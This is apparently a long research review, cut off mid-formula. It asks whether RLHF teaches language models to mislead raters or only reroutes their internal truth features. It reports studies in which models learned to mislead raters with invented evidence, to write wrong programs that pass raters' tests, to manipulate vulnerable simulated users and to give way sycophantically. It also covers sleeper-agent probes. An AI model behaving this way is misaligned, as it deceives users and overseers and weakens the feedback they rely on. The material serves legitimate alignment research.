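The measurements of raters' preferences showed which answer earned more reward, but they didn't account for changes in raters' beliefs. A model that can argue may change what a rater believes. For example, a rater who was unsure about Australia's capital might accept "Sydney" after reading a fluent paragraph in its favour. If training improves the model's arguments for false answers, raters will approve false answers to more questions at the end of training than at the start.

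### Three minutes for a long story

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers before and after preference training. They distinguished whether an answer is correct from whether a person with limited time approves it, and both from the automatic score that training raises. They hypothesized that raising the score would increase approval without increasing correctness.

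In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model received a question about a story and two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. It had to choose one and argue for it. Wen and colleagues trained the model in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on human verdicts that Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) collected on such arguments for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

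In the programming task, a model wrote Python programs, which counted as correct if they passed every test in the dataset, an average of 34 per problem. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they watched how people check programs. Because their subjects wrote about 2.4 simple tests each, they rewarded the model for any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between different people's verdicts. Human verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with actual correctness.

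Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers about stories, with three minutes for each answer. Ten computing and engineering students judged programs, and they had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts. The readers could consult the story, but the stories average about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read.

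| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three runs. The increases in approved wrong answers, which the paper's abstract gives as "24.1%" and "18.3%", are in percentage points. In relative terms, raters approved about 60 per cent more wrong answers than before. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. The raters didn't try less hard, either. The readers used their full three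 minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The raters' comments suggest how the model became more convincing. Before training, it often argued for one option and ended up defending the other, or invented evidence that had nothing to do with its answer. After training, its arguments were consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics supported its answer. Its wrong programs became harder to read and passed raters' tests more often. For one problem, the trained model's program passed all of a rater's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the rater's first test, though it passed 58.3 per cent of the full set.

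Wen and colleagues also ran the same kind of training with correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and raters' approval of wrong answers increased much less than it had under training for approval, so the choice of reward mattered, not just the additional training. On the reading task, this model's explanations were generally unconvincing because it wasn't rewarded for improving them, and raters often marked themselves unsure.

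### What the reward model never saw

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) argue that much of this result may come from faults in the training code. While trying to build on the experiment, they found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens before giving it to the language model. GPT-4o rated 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model scored each argument using only the question, the options and the argument itself, without any of the story.

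The model had little chance of learning to answer correctly in these conditions. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the Chatbot Arena reward model, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original paper. But their trained models gave one letter in about 98 per cent of answers, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. The published version of the model from before preference training already answered "B" 88.5 per cent of the time. With two options, a model that always gives the same letter will be right about half the time, and it can increase its reward only by arguing better for that letter.

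They then fixed the setup by giving both models the whole story, which required a newer language model, Llama 3.1, that could take in longer texts. They also had the language model reason before answering and instructed the reward model to look for evidence. With these changes, reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy went from 49 to 72 per cent.

Because this run differed from the original in several ways, Chandna and colleagues did another that kept the new model and instructions but again withheld most of the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the large gain depended on access to the story. But accuracy did not fall as reward rose, so withholding the text does not by itself reproduce the original pattern. Either the new model or the new instructions were enough to remove the decline, but the researchers did not test which.

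Chandna and colleagues' critique is also limited, because they repaired only the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model and used no human raters. Nobody has measured whether people approve more or fewer of the repaired model's wrong answers. A model that is right 72 per cent of the time could still argue persuasively for its wrong answers in the other 28 per cent. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They dispute that the experiment they criticise shows how often the incentive takes effect under standard training.

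The original team replied that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long source for every answer. The team also pointed out that judges in earlier studies, including Khan and colleagues' study, had not seen the full text. This defense has some merit, since the reward models of real chatbots also score claims without access to the sources. But Khan and colleagues' judges had help that this reward model lacked, such as a tool to confirm that a quotation came from the story. The team gave a weaker reason for showing the language model only a tenth of the story, which was that some training software shortens texts in this way.

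These objections apply less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off the end of about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But most descriptions were complete, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The evidence is still limited, because it comes from one small model and ten raters.

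Even if the programming result holds, the model could have produced it without representing what raters believe. Training rewarded programs that passed simple tests, and the raters also wrote simple tests. A model could have learnt to handle small, ordinary inputs but not others, without any feature that tracked a person checking its work.

### Whether the facts can reach the reward

Sober's distinction between selection of a thing and selection for a property helps explain the conflicting results on the reading task. If a story were replaced with one in which the opposite answer is correct, and the question, options and argument stayed the same, the argument would get exactly the same reward in the original setup, because the reward model never sees the story. The reward therefore can't select for truth, except where the wording of the options gives the answer away. In the repaired setup,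 the replacement would change what the reward model reads, so it could change the reward.

To become more accurate through training, the model also needs a way to find out the facts. The table shows the four combinations.

| Language model has the facts | Judge has the facts | What training can select for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Plausible options and convincing arguments | Wen and colleagues' reading task |
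| No | Yes | Truth, but the model can only guess at it | None among these studies |
| Yes | No | Convincing arguments, and truth where it is easier to argue for | Khan and colleagues' debates |
| Yes | Yes | Truth, so far as the judge makes use of the facts | Chandna and colleagues' repaired run |

The reading task in its original form is therefore poor evidence that preference training turns a truth feature into one that tracks approval. A truth feature can't help a model choose between two answers about a story it has not read. If training failed to reinforce the feature or rewarded the model for ignoring it, this would show what happens when tracking truth is useless. Chatbots normally have some relevant knowledge, such as the capital of Australia, so tracking truth can help them answer.

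The repaired run shows no sign that the model shifted toward approval. But it also does not show that the reward selected for truth rather than for what the judge believed, because a judge who has read the story will usually believe the correct answer.

The repaired run does count against a stronger claim, made in *The Polite Liar* (2025). The paper draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which is speech produced for its effect on an audience without regard to whether it is true. According to the paper, the signals used in RLHF do not encode truth, so "truth carries no gradient", meaning that becoming more truthful does not increase reward. Yet accuracy rose by 23 points in that run, where the reward model had learnt from ordinary human preferences. A reward that does not encode truth can still make a model more truthful if true answers score higher on average than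 false ones.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) makes a related argument and describes in more detail how indifference to truth appears in a model's output. Besides sycophancy, it lists empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. Paltering matters for the dispute over features because a model can palter while every sentence it produces is true. A probe applied to each sentence separately might then detect nothing wrong, even if it tracks truth accurately.

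### A probe for intended deception

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe could detect the trained model's wrong answers from its internal activity. They started from a method Anthropic researchers had developed for "sleeper agents", models trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe's direction is the difference between a model's activity on two short exchanges. In both, someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other.

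On the sleeper agent, this worked almost perfectly, scoring 99.3 per cent. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen flawed output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, so 50 per cent is chance. Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method by replacing the direction with a small neural network and searching over layers and training settings. Even the best version did little better than chance on the model they had trained with RLHF.

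The probe may have failed because the model didn't know its answers were wrong, which is a simpler explanation than preference training having damaged its truth features. A sleeper agent has learnt to produce sound code in one condition and flawed code in another, so its internal activity must differ between the two. But a 7-billion-parameter model that fails a hard programming problem may have no internal sign that its program is wrong, because it can't tell. The same is true of a model that guesses about a story it hasn't read.

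Wen and colleagues do not report running the probe on the same model before preference training, which would have made the test more directly relevant to truth features. A fall from a high score to chance would suggest that training had changed or hidden something. Without that comparison, the result shows only that a probe that detects planted deception can fail to detect mistakes that arise in training. Cooney later found a similar gap, with detectors doing much worse on trained falsehoods than on prompted ones, but had verified that those models still believed the truth.

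### Rewarding a change of mind

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) measured persuasion directly. In its experiments, 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talked about a political issue with one of 19 language models, which were instructed to argue for a fixed position. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers also used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims.

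To make models more persuasive, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, a second model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and this reward model chose one. On the open Llama models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Fine-tuning the same models on about 9,000 successful conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.89 points and did not significantly change persuasion.

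These figures show which replies a reward for persuasion favors, but they can't show how training on that reward would change a network. The reward model only chose among finished replies, and the weights of the model that wrote them stayed the same, so the selection didn't change any truth feature in that model.

The loss of accuracy also seems to have been a side effect of making more claims. Models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and those that made more claims tended to get a larger share of them wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate,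 compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. The number of accurate claims therefore also more than tripled, from about 5 to 15. The reward favoured quantity, so a model that could add claims without losing accuracy would have been rewarded just as much.

The study includes one comparison closer to ordinary post-training. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as the same size and attribute the difference to post-training. But OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so we can't tell from this comparison whether rewards for approval were responsible.

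Rewarding persuasion is also different from rewarding approval. Suppose a user already believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A sycophantic assistant that agrees may win full approval, but it would earn nothing from a reward for changing the user's mind. An assistant that persuaded the user that the capital is Canberra would earn that reward, as would one that persuaded a better-informed user that it is Sydney. Under both kinds of reward, a claim earns credit for its effect on a person, whether or not anyone has checked it.

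How far a rater's approval reflects truth depends on whether people can recognise false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found little sign that they can. In 18,978 conversations, mostly about political issues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt they had learnt as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The average number of claims per conversation explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent.

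This is some of the best evidence for the approval argument's assumptions about raters, but the participants were reading long messages in a live conversation about policy, not rating answers. Many of the claims were statistics they had no reason to know. A rater comparing two answers about Australia's capital can more easily tell which is correct.

Prior knowledge seems to help people resist false arguments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares models that argue for true and for false answers. When listeners were unsure, the models were equally persuasive for both. When listeners were already confident of the truth, arguments for the false answer were relatively less persuasive. But this protection was limited, because listeners gave only 21 per cent of initial answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those were wrong.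 If raters resemble these listeners, approval training will favour true answers most strongly when raters are already confident of the truth, which is when a model's arguments matter least.

### When two models argue

Khan and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that more persuasive models led judges to more correct answers. In their experiments, two strong models argued for opposing answers over several rounds, using a source text that the weaker judge could not read. These debates improved the judges' accuracy even before the debaters were made more persuasive.

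Both this result and Wen and colleagues' can be true, because more persuasive arguments can mislead a judge who hears only one model but help a judge who hears both sides. Suppose a judge gives the best argument for the true answer a strength of 1.0 and the best argument for the false one 0.6, and training doubles both. A judge who hears a single model approves its answer with probability σ(strength − 1), where 1 is a fixed standard, so the chance of approving the false answer rises from 40 to 55 per cent. A judge who hears both sides chooses the true answer with probability σ(strength of true − strength of false), which rises from 60 to 69 per cent.

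Accuracy rises in the example because training helps the true side more in absolute terms. If training added the same amount to both strengths, accuracy would not change, and if it helped the false side more, accuracy would fall. A debater who can quote the source has an advantage when the source supports their side. That advantage may disappear when there is no hidden evidence to reveal.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports in its review of the field that debate does not consistently beat a judge who simply answers the question when the debaters and the judge have the same information. In that case, debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The review also cites an argument that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a more varied jury might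 reduce this risk. Systematic errors also limit the benefit of polling more raters, which averages out random errors but not biases the raters share.

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debate helped a judge reach a verdict. Debate can change what preference training selects for only if that verdict also serves as a reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies this use, in which a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answer and may also see a critic's argument. The paper cites earlier work on four oversight games in which debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised model grew stronger.

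Training the debaters brings back some of the original problem. In a 2026 experiment on mathematical reasoning, which the review also describes, training on a weaker judge's verdicts made the answering model more accurate, but the critic learnt to win with spurious objections. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports better results with feedback from AI judges. Debate kept the judge accurate throughout training, raised the answering model's peak accuracy and prevented the decline that followed the peak without debate.

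We would expect this rise and fall from the earlier arithmetic about raters' errors. While a model makes many mistakes that the judge can see, the easiest way to gain reward is to correct them. Once it has corrected most of them, it can gain the remaining reward by giving wrong answers that the judge accepts. A single training run can therefore select for true answers at first and for convincing errors later. If a feature helped with both, neither the truth argument nor the approval argument would fit its whole history.

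### Rewards from users and audiences

Chandna and colleagues regard feedback from users as more dangerous than feedback from paid annotators. Annotators have instructions and may have time to check an answer, while users who click a thumbs-up have no obligation to judge it accurately. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will give an answer a "love" reaction. Over ten past updates to a deployed model, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of these reactions. The paper recommends combining the reward model with separate checks, including one for factual accuracy, because alone it would give too much weight to positive tone. Such a reward, like raters' preference for tactful answers, need not depend on what users or raters believe is true.

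*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. Measures of misaligned behaviour rose in nine of ten cases. Training models to compete for an audience can therefore increase misaligned behaviour, but a simulated audience may be easier or harder to mislead than a real one. The training also rewarded success with the audience, which differs from a rater's approval of an answer.

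*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Marcus Williams and Carroll (2024), is the most informative of these studies for truth features. Carroll also co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues. Williams and Carroll used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learnt to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learnt to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

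Manipulating only vulnerable users can increase a model's average reward very slightly. Suppose that an honest answer receives a reward of 0.5 from every user, while a manipulative one receives 1 from the vulnerable 2 per cent and nothing from the rest. A model that is always honest averages 0.5, one that manipulates everyone averages 0.02, and one that manipulates only the vulnerable users averages 0.51. The models in these experiments learned this narrow change without difficulty.

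This is evidence for one part of the approval argument, that a few exploitable people can shape what a model does even when most feedback favours honesty. It is weaker evidence that the model stops tracking the truth, because the model still needs accurate information to serve the other 98 per cent of people well.

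## Whether the change reaches truth features or only their use

Researchers have to compare a model's internal activity before and after preference training to find out whether the training changes a truth feature or only how the model uses it. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* for the kind of truth direction that Marks and Tegmark had described.

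### The truth direction before and after post-training

Du and colleagues mainly compare three versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters: Meta's base model, Meta's Instruct model, and a supervised version that the Tülu 3 project fine-tuned on example answers alone, without preference training. The Instruct model had gone through all of Meta's post-training stages, which Du and colleagues do not list, so we can't tell from their results how much of any change came from preference training. Comparing the Instruct model with the supervised version would not isolate that effect either, because Meta did not build the Instruct model from the Tülu one. Du and colleagues also ran the same tests on the base and Instruct versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters.

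The researchers first checked where each model stores facts, using a method called patching. They ran a model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on a false one with a different subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They then repeated the false run, but replaced the activity at one word and one layer with the activity from the true run. If the replacement moves the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", the activity at that point carries some of the relevant fact. The maps of these points for the Llama base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. One of those sets came from the supervised model's training data, which makes it less likely that the tests missed the facts post-training had touched.

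When Du and colleagues patched activity from the base model into the post-trained models, it almost always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. A test for only the old representations would miss the new ones.

They found each model's truth direction from the difference of averages, as Marks and Tegmark had, using layer 12 of the Llama models. The directions for the base, supervised and Instruct models had high cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The directions can be compared because post-training starts from the base model's weights, so a direction can keep its meaning from one model to the next.

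They then tested the base model's direction in the Instruct model. In one test, they fitted a probe to five sets of statements and used it to classify a sixth. In the other, they pushed the model's activity along the direction to try to make it give the wrong label. An effect of 0 means the push changed nothing, and 1 means the model became completely confident in the wrong label.

| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct model | Base probe on Instruct model | Effect of Instruct direction on Instruct model | Effect of base direction on Instruct model |
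|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical elements | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's probe was at most 2.3 points less accurate than the Instruct model's own, and on three of the six sets it was more accurate. The base model's direction also flipped the Instruct model's answers about as well as the Instruct model's own direction did. The Mistral models showed the same pattern.

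On the cities set, the base model's probe classified the Instruct model's activity with 95.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 81.1 per cent for the base model's own activity. The direction had hardly moved, but true and false statements were easier to tell apart along it. We would expect this improvement if the truth argument were right, but the support is weak because accuracy changed much less on the other sets and fell slightly on two of them.

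### A direction that did change

Du and colleagues repeated the comparison for refusal of harmful requests. They found a refusal direction in each model by comparing its activity on harmful and harmless requests. This time the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the post-trained models.

Du and colleagues gave the Instruct model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't". The model refused 98 per cent of the harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its activity cut this to 1 per cent, while removing the base model's direction left it at 95 per cent. Adding its own direction while it processed the harmless requests made it refuse all of them, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8 per cent.

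The contrast makes the result for truth more convincing, because it shows that the method can detect a change. But the base model already separated true statements from false ones, while it refused only 21 per cent of harmful requests, so training had to build most of the refusal behaviour. The supervised version's refusal direction also differed from the base model's, so training on example answers produced a new direction without preference training.

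Du and colleagues also cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who studied preference training by itself in a model trained with direct preference optimisation. This method learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Training made the model less toxic, but the internal vectors that promote toxic text remained, and the model had learnt many small adjustments that bypassed them. On the preservation view, truth features similarly survive training and later processing works around them. However, toxicity is a different property from truth, and raters usually recognise it easily.

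### What stability on simple facts leaves open

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training generally preserves the internal representation of truthfulness. Their tests support this for plain statements, with no user or opinion in the prompt. The numbers in the table would therefore be the same even if preference training had made the truth feature active on "Sydney is the capital of Australia" only when a user has just said so.

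The tests also can't distinguish truth from approval because of how the direction is computed. The truth direction is the average activity over true statements minus the average over all other statements. An approval direction would be computed the same way, using the statements raters would accept in place of the true ones. If raters judge every statement correctly, the two directions are identical, whatever the network is doing. Most raters can judge whether a giraffe is a crustacean. They may not know which country an inventor lived in, but no one collected their judgments of those statements, so even that set can't separate truth from approval. Separating them requires false statements that raters accept and true ones that they reject.

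The stable direction is therefore evidence that post-training preserved what the feature correlates with on easy statements. It can't show that the feature kept its function, because a probe measures the feature's current activity, not why training kept it. Training might have kept the feature only because it helps the model get approval.

### Where the user's opinion enters

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put the user's opinion into the prompt and followed its effect through the layers. They gave seven models of similar size multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. When the user stated a belief in a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average. Claims of expertise changed this rate little, by no more than 4.4 per cent for any model. Grammatical person had a larger effect, and "I believe" produced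 more agreement than "they believe" in every model.

The lowest rate among the seven models was 46.6 per cent, and two of them, OPT and Pythia, are base models. A model can therefore follow a user's opinion without preference training. A weak model that does not know the answer may just copy a letter from the prompt, so these results do not necessarily show that the opinion overrode what OPT and Pythia knew.

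Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to see when the opinion took effect. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the activity at an earlier layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. In Llama 3.1 Instruct, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a strong lead in the first ten layers. The correct answer then pulled ahead if the prompt contained no opinion. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the user's answer began to pull ahead around layers 16 to 19, and the correct answer never established a strong lead.

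Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but the logit lens detects only information that is already in the form of an answer. A truth feature could separate helium from hydrogen perfectly at layer 12 and have no effect on the lens, because the model has not yet selected an answer letter. Their patching experiment also shows little about where the agreement began. Replacing the Llama model's activity with activity from a run without the opinion reduced agreement by 36 per cent, but they made the replacement at layer 32, the model's last, where activity has almost become the answer.

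Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, examined the same Llama model and two others with a more careful control. They used science questions that a model answered correctly by itself but wrongly once the user stated an opinion. In one example, the correct answer is D, helium, but the user believes it is B, hydrogen. The control prompt leaves out the opinion and swaps the labels of the two answers, so helium becomes B. The model answers "B" to both prompts, which is correct only in the control.

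They then copied activity at the prompt's last word from the original run into each of the other two, one layer at a time. In the run with swapped labels, the copying had almost no effect before layer 17, but in the run with the user's opinion, it began to restore the original answer at around layer 12. So information about the user's opinion reaches the last word several layers before the model selects an answer there, and it biases that selection.

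This result bears on whether the opinion damages the model's knowledge. Between layers 12 and 17, Chen and colleagues replaced activity only at the last word, so activity at all the other words still came from the run with the opinion. Yet the model moved back towards "helium", which means the information it needed to pick the correct answer had survived elsewhere in the prompt.

Chen and colleagues also found which attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from one word's position to another, carry the user's opinion. A small group of early heads carried the user's answer but not the correct one. Later heads carried whichever answer the model was about to give, whether or not the prompt included an opinion. Disabling the early heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. Mostly the same heads carried opinions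 about trivia questions that had no answer letters. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer.

These findings fit the preservation view well, because the opinion affects the answer through a separate route, and the model answers correctly when that route is blocked. But Chen and colleagues did not measure a truth feature, and all three of their models had already gone through post-training. Their experiments show how such a model comes to agree with the opinion, but not whether preference training built the route, strengthened one built in pretraining, or altered anything else.

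### Agreeing with a truth and agreeing with a falsehood

If preference training had turned the truth feature into a feature for what the user accepts, the model should represent agreement with a true claim and agreement with a false one similarly. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, using sums and simple facts that the model knows. They call it sycophantic agreement when a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and the answer repeats this, and genuine agreement when the user claims that it is 6 and the answer repeats that. They separately varied whether the answer praised the user.

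The researchers computed a direction for each of three behaviours (sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise) from the difference between average activity with and without it. In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. These early layers represented whether the answer agreed with the user, but not whether the user was right. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both at every layer. Four other models showed the same pattern.

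Vennemeyer and colleagues also changed the behaviours one at a time. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the layers of Qwen3-30B, and changed the rates of the others by about 1 point at most. In the Llama 3.1 model, the figures were 7.1 and 0.6 points. The behaviours separated less clearly on harder questions about popular misconceptions, where the unsteered model agreed with the user's misinformation in almost half of its answers. On those questions, the steering still changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as it changed genuine agreement.

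Vennemeyer and colleagues do not isolate a direction for truth itself, and they leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. But the answer repeats the user's claim in both sycophantic and genuine agreement, so the main difference is whether the claim is true. A model whose middle layers distinguish the two must still represent something close to truth while it processes an answer that agrees with the user. This counts against the idea that preference training leaves a model with only a feature for what the user accepts.

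The examples limit how far this result generalizes. The unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim on these easy questions, so it presumably did not write most of the sycophantic answers itself. A model that processes "18 − 12 = 5" in an answer it would not have given may represent the error more strongly than one that was about to give that answer.

### A truth probe that works less well after post-training

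Ying and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting falsehoods that the models produced themselves. They first asked each model science questions from MMLU to get its own answers. They then repeated the questions with a short biography in which the user claimed a relevant doctorate and stated an answer. They kept cases where the model abandoned its own answer for the user's, and paired each with a case where the same user stated the answer the model already favoured. The model agrees with the user in both cases of a pair, but contradicts its earlier answer in only one.

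They tested whether probes fitted to ordinary true and false statements could tell the two halves apart, using the same ranking score as Wen and colleagues, on which 0.5 is chance. The probes scored about 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), and 0.59 and 0.62 in the post-trained versions.

This fall is better evidence of change in the features themselves than anything in the layer studies. The approval argument predicts such a fall, because a truth feature that came to follow what the user accepts would respond the same way to both halves of a pair, and a probe reading it would drop to chance. The post-trained models are much closer to chance than their base versions.

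However, the models still distinguished sycophantic cases from honest ones. Probes that Ying and colleagues fitted to the sycophantic cases separated the two almost perfectly in the 70-billion-parameter post-trained model. A single probe fitted to every kind of case also did well on all of them. So the model still represents the fact that it is contradicting its own answer, but along a different direction from the one for plain facts. Ying and colleagues therefore describe the change as a reorganisation, in which post-training moves sycophantic falsehoods away from other falsehoods.

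The new direction may track disagreement between the user and the model rather than truth. In every sycophantic case, the user's answer conflicts with the one the model would have given, so a feature that detected this conflict would separate the pairs perfectly without tracking truth. A model that had learnt to flatter could use such a feature, since it has to detect a disagreement in order to give way. When Ying and colleagues pushed activity along the sycophancy direction, the model became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on factual questions, which did not happen with most of the other domain-specific directions.

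The size of the fall is also uncertain. In two Qwen models it appeared only when Ying and colleagues increased the regularisation, a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small. The sycophantic cases came from each model's own answers, so the questions may differ between a base model and its post-trained version. The post-trained models had gone through all of their developers' post-training stages, so the fall might come from supervised training or a new chat format rather than from raters' preferences.

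Ying and colleagues compared the directions as well as the probes' scores, and they found that ordinary cosine similarity can mislead. A model's activity varies a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others, but cosine similarity counts them all equally. Their alternative weights each direction by how much the activity varies along it. For probes *a* and *b* and a matrix Σ that records how the activity varies, it is

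$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b) = \frac{a^{\top}\Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^{\top}\Sigma\, b}}.$$

In a network with only two dimensions, the probes *a* = (1, 3) and *b* = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But if the activity has a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, the similarity weighted by variance is (100 − 0.09)/(100 + 0.09), or about 0.998, and the two probes would classify almost every statement the same way. In Ying and colleagues' data, the weighted measure predicted almost exactly how well a probe trained on one kind of truth worked on another, and the ordinary measure predicted it much less well. Du and colleagues' transfer tests are therefore stronger evidence of a stable truth direction than their cosine similarities are.

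The weighted measure also showed that the directions for plain facts and for sycophantic cases were closer together in the base models than in the post-trained ones. Both this study and Du and colleagues' include Llama 3.1 8B, but their findings are compatible because they made different comparisons. Du and colleagues compared readings of plain facts in two models and found little change. Ying and colleagues compared plain facts with sycophantic answers inside each model and found that the relation between them had changed. Post-training can leave the direction for plain facts unchanged and still change how the model's activity lies along it after a user has stated an opinion.

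In the Sydney case, then, the truth feature may correctly classify "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true in isolation, both before and after training, yet come to predict the model's answer poorly when the user insists on Sydney. Whether that counts as a change in the feature or in its inputs is partly a matter of definition, because a feature's activity depends on everything upstream of it, including any attention heads that carry the user's opinion. If those heads now feed into the feature, it responds differently to opinions even though its direction is the same.

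### Beliefs read from answers

Preference training is easier to isolate when researchers do it themselves or use models made for the purpose. *Machine Bullshit* compares Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In its main test, the model acts as a shopping assistant. It sees a table of product features, while the customer sees only the prices and asks for a product with a particular feature. The table may show that the cheapest product has the feature, show that it doesn't, or leave that entry blank. The figures below show how often the 8-billion-parameter model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

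| What the assistant's table shows | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The table leaves it blank | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training taught the model to give customers good news, and the association between what the table showed and what the model claimed fell from 0.575 to 0.269, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

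This could happen because the model no longer registers what the table says, or because it registers it and says something else. To tell these apart, *Machine Bullshit* measures the model's belief separately from its claims. The researchers ask the model the same thing as a multiple-choice question and take the probability of its first answer token as its belief, *p*. A second language model judges whether the assistant's reply to the customer made the claim, with *y* = 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. The Bullshit Index is

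$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|, \qquad r(p,y) = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

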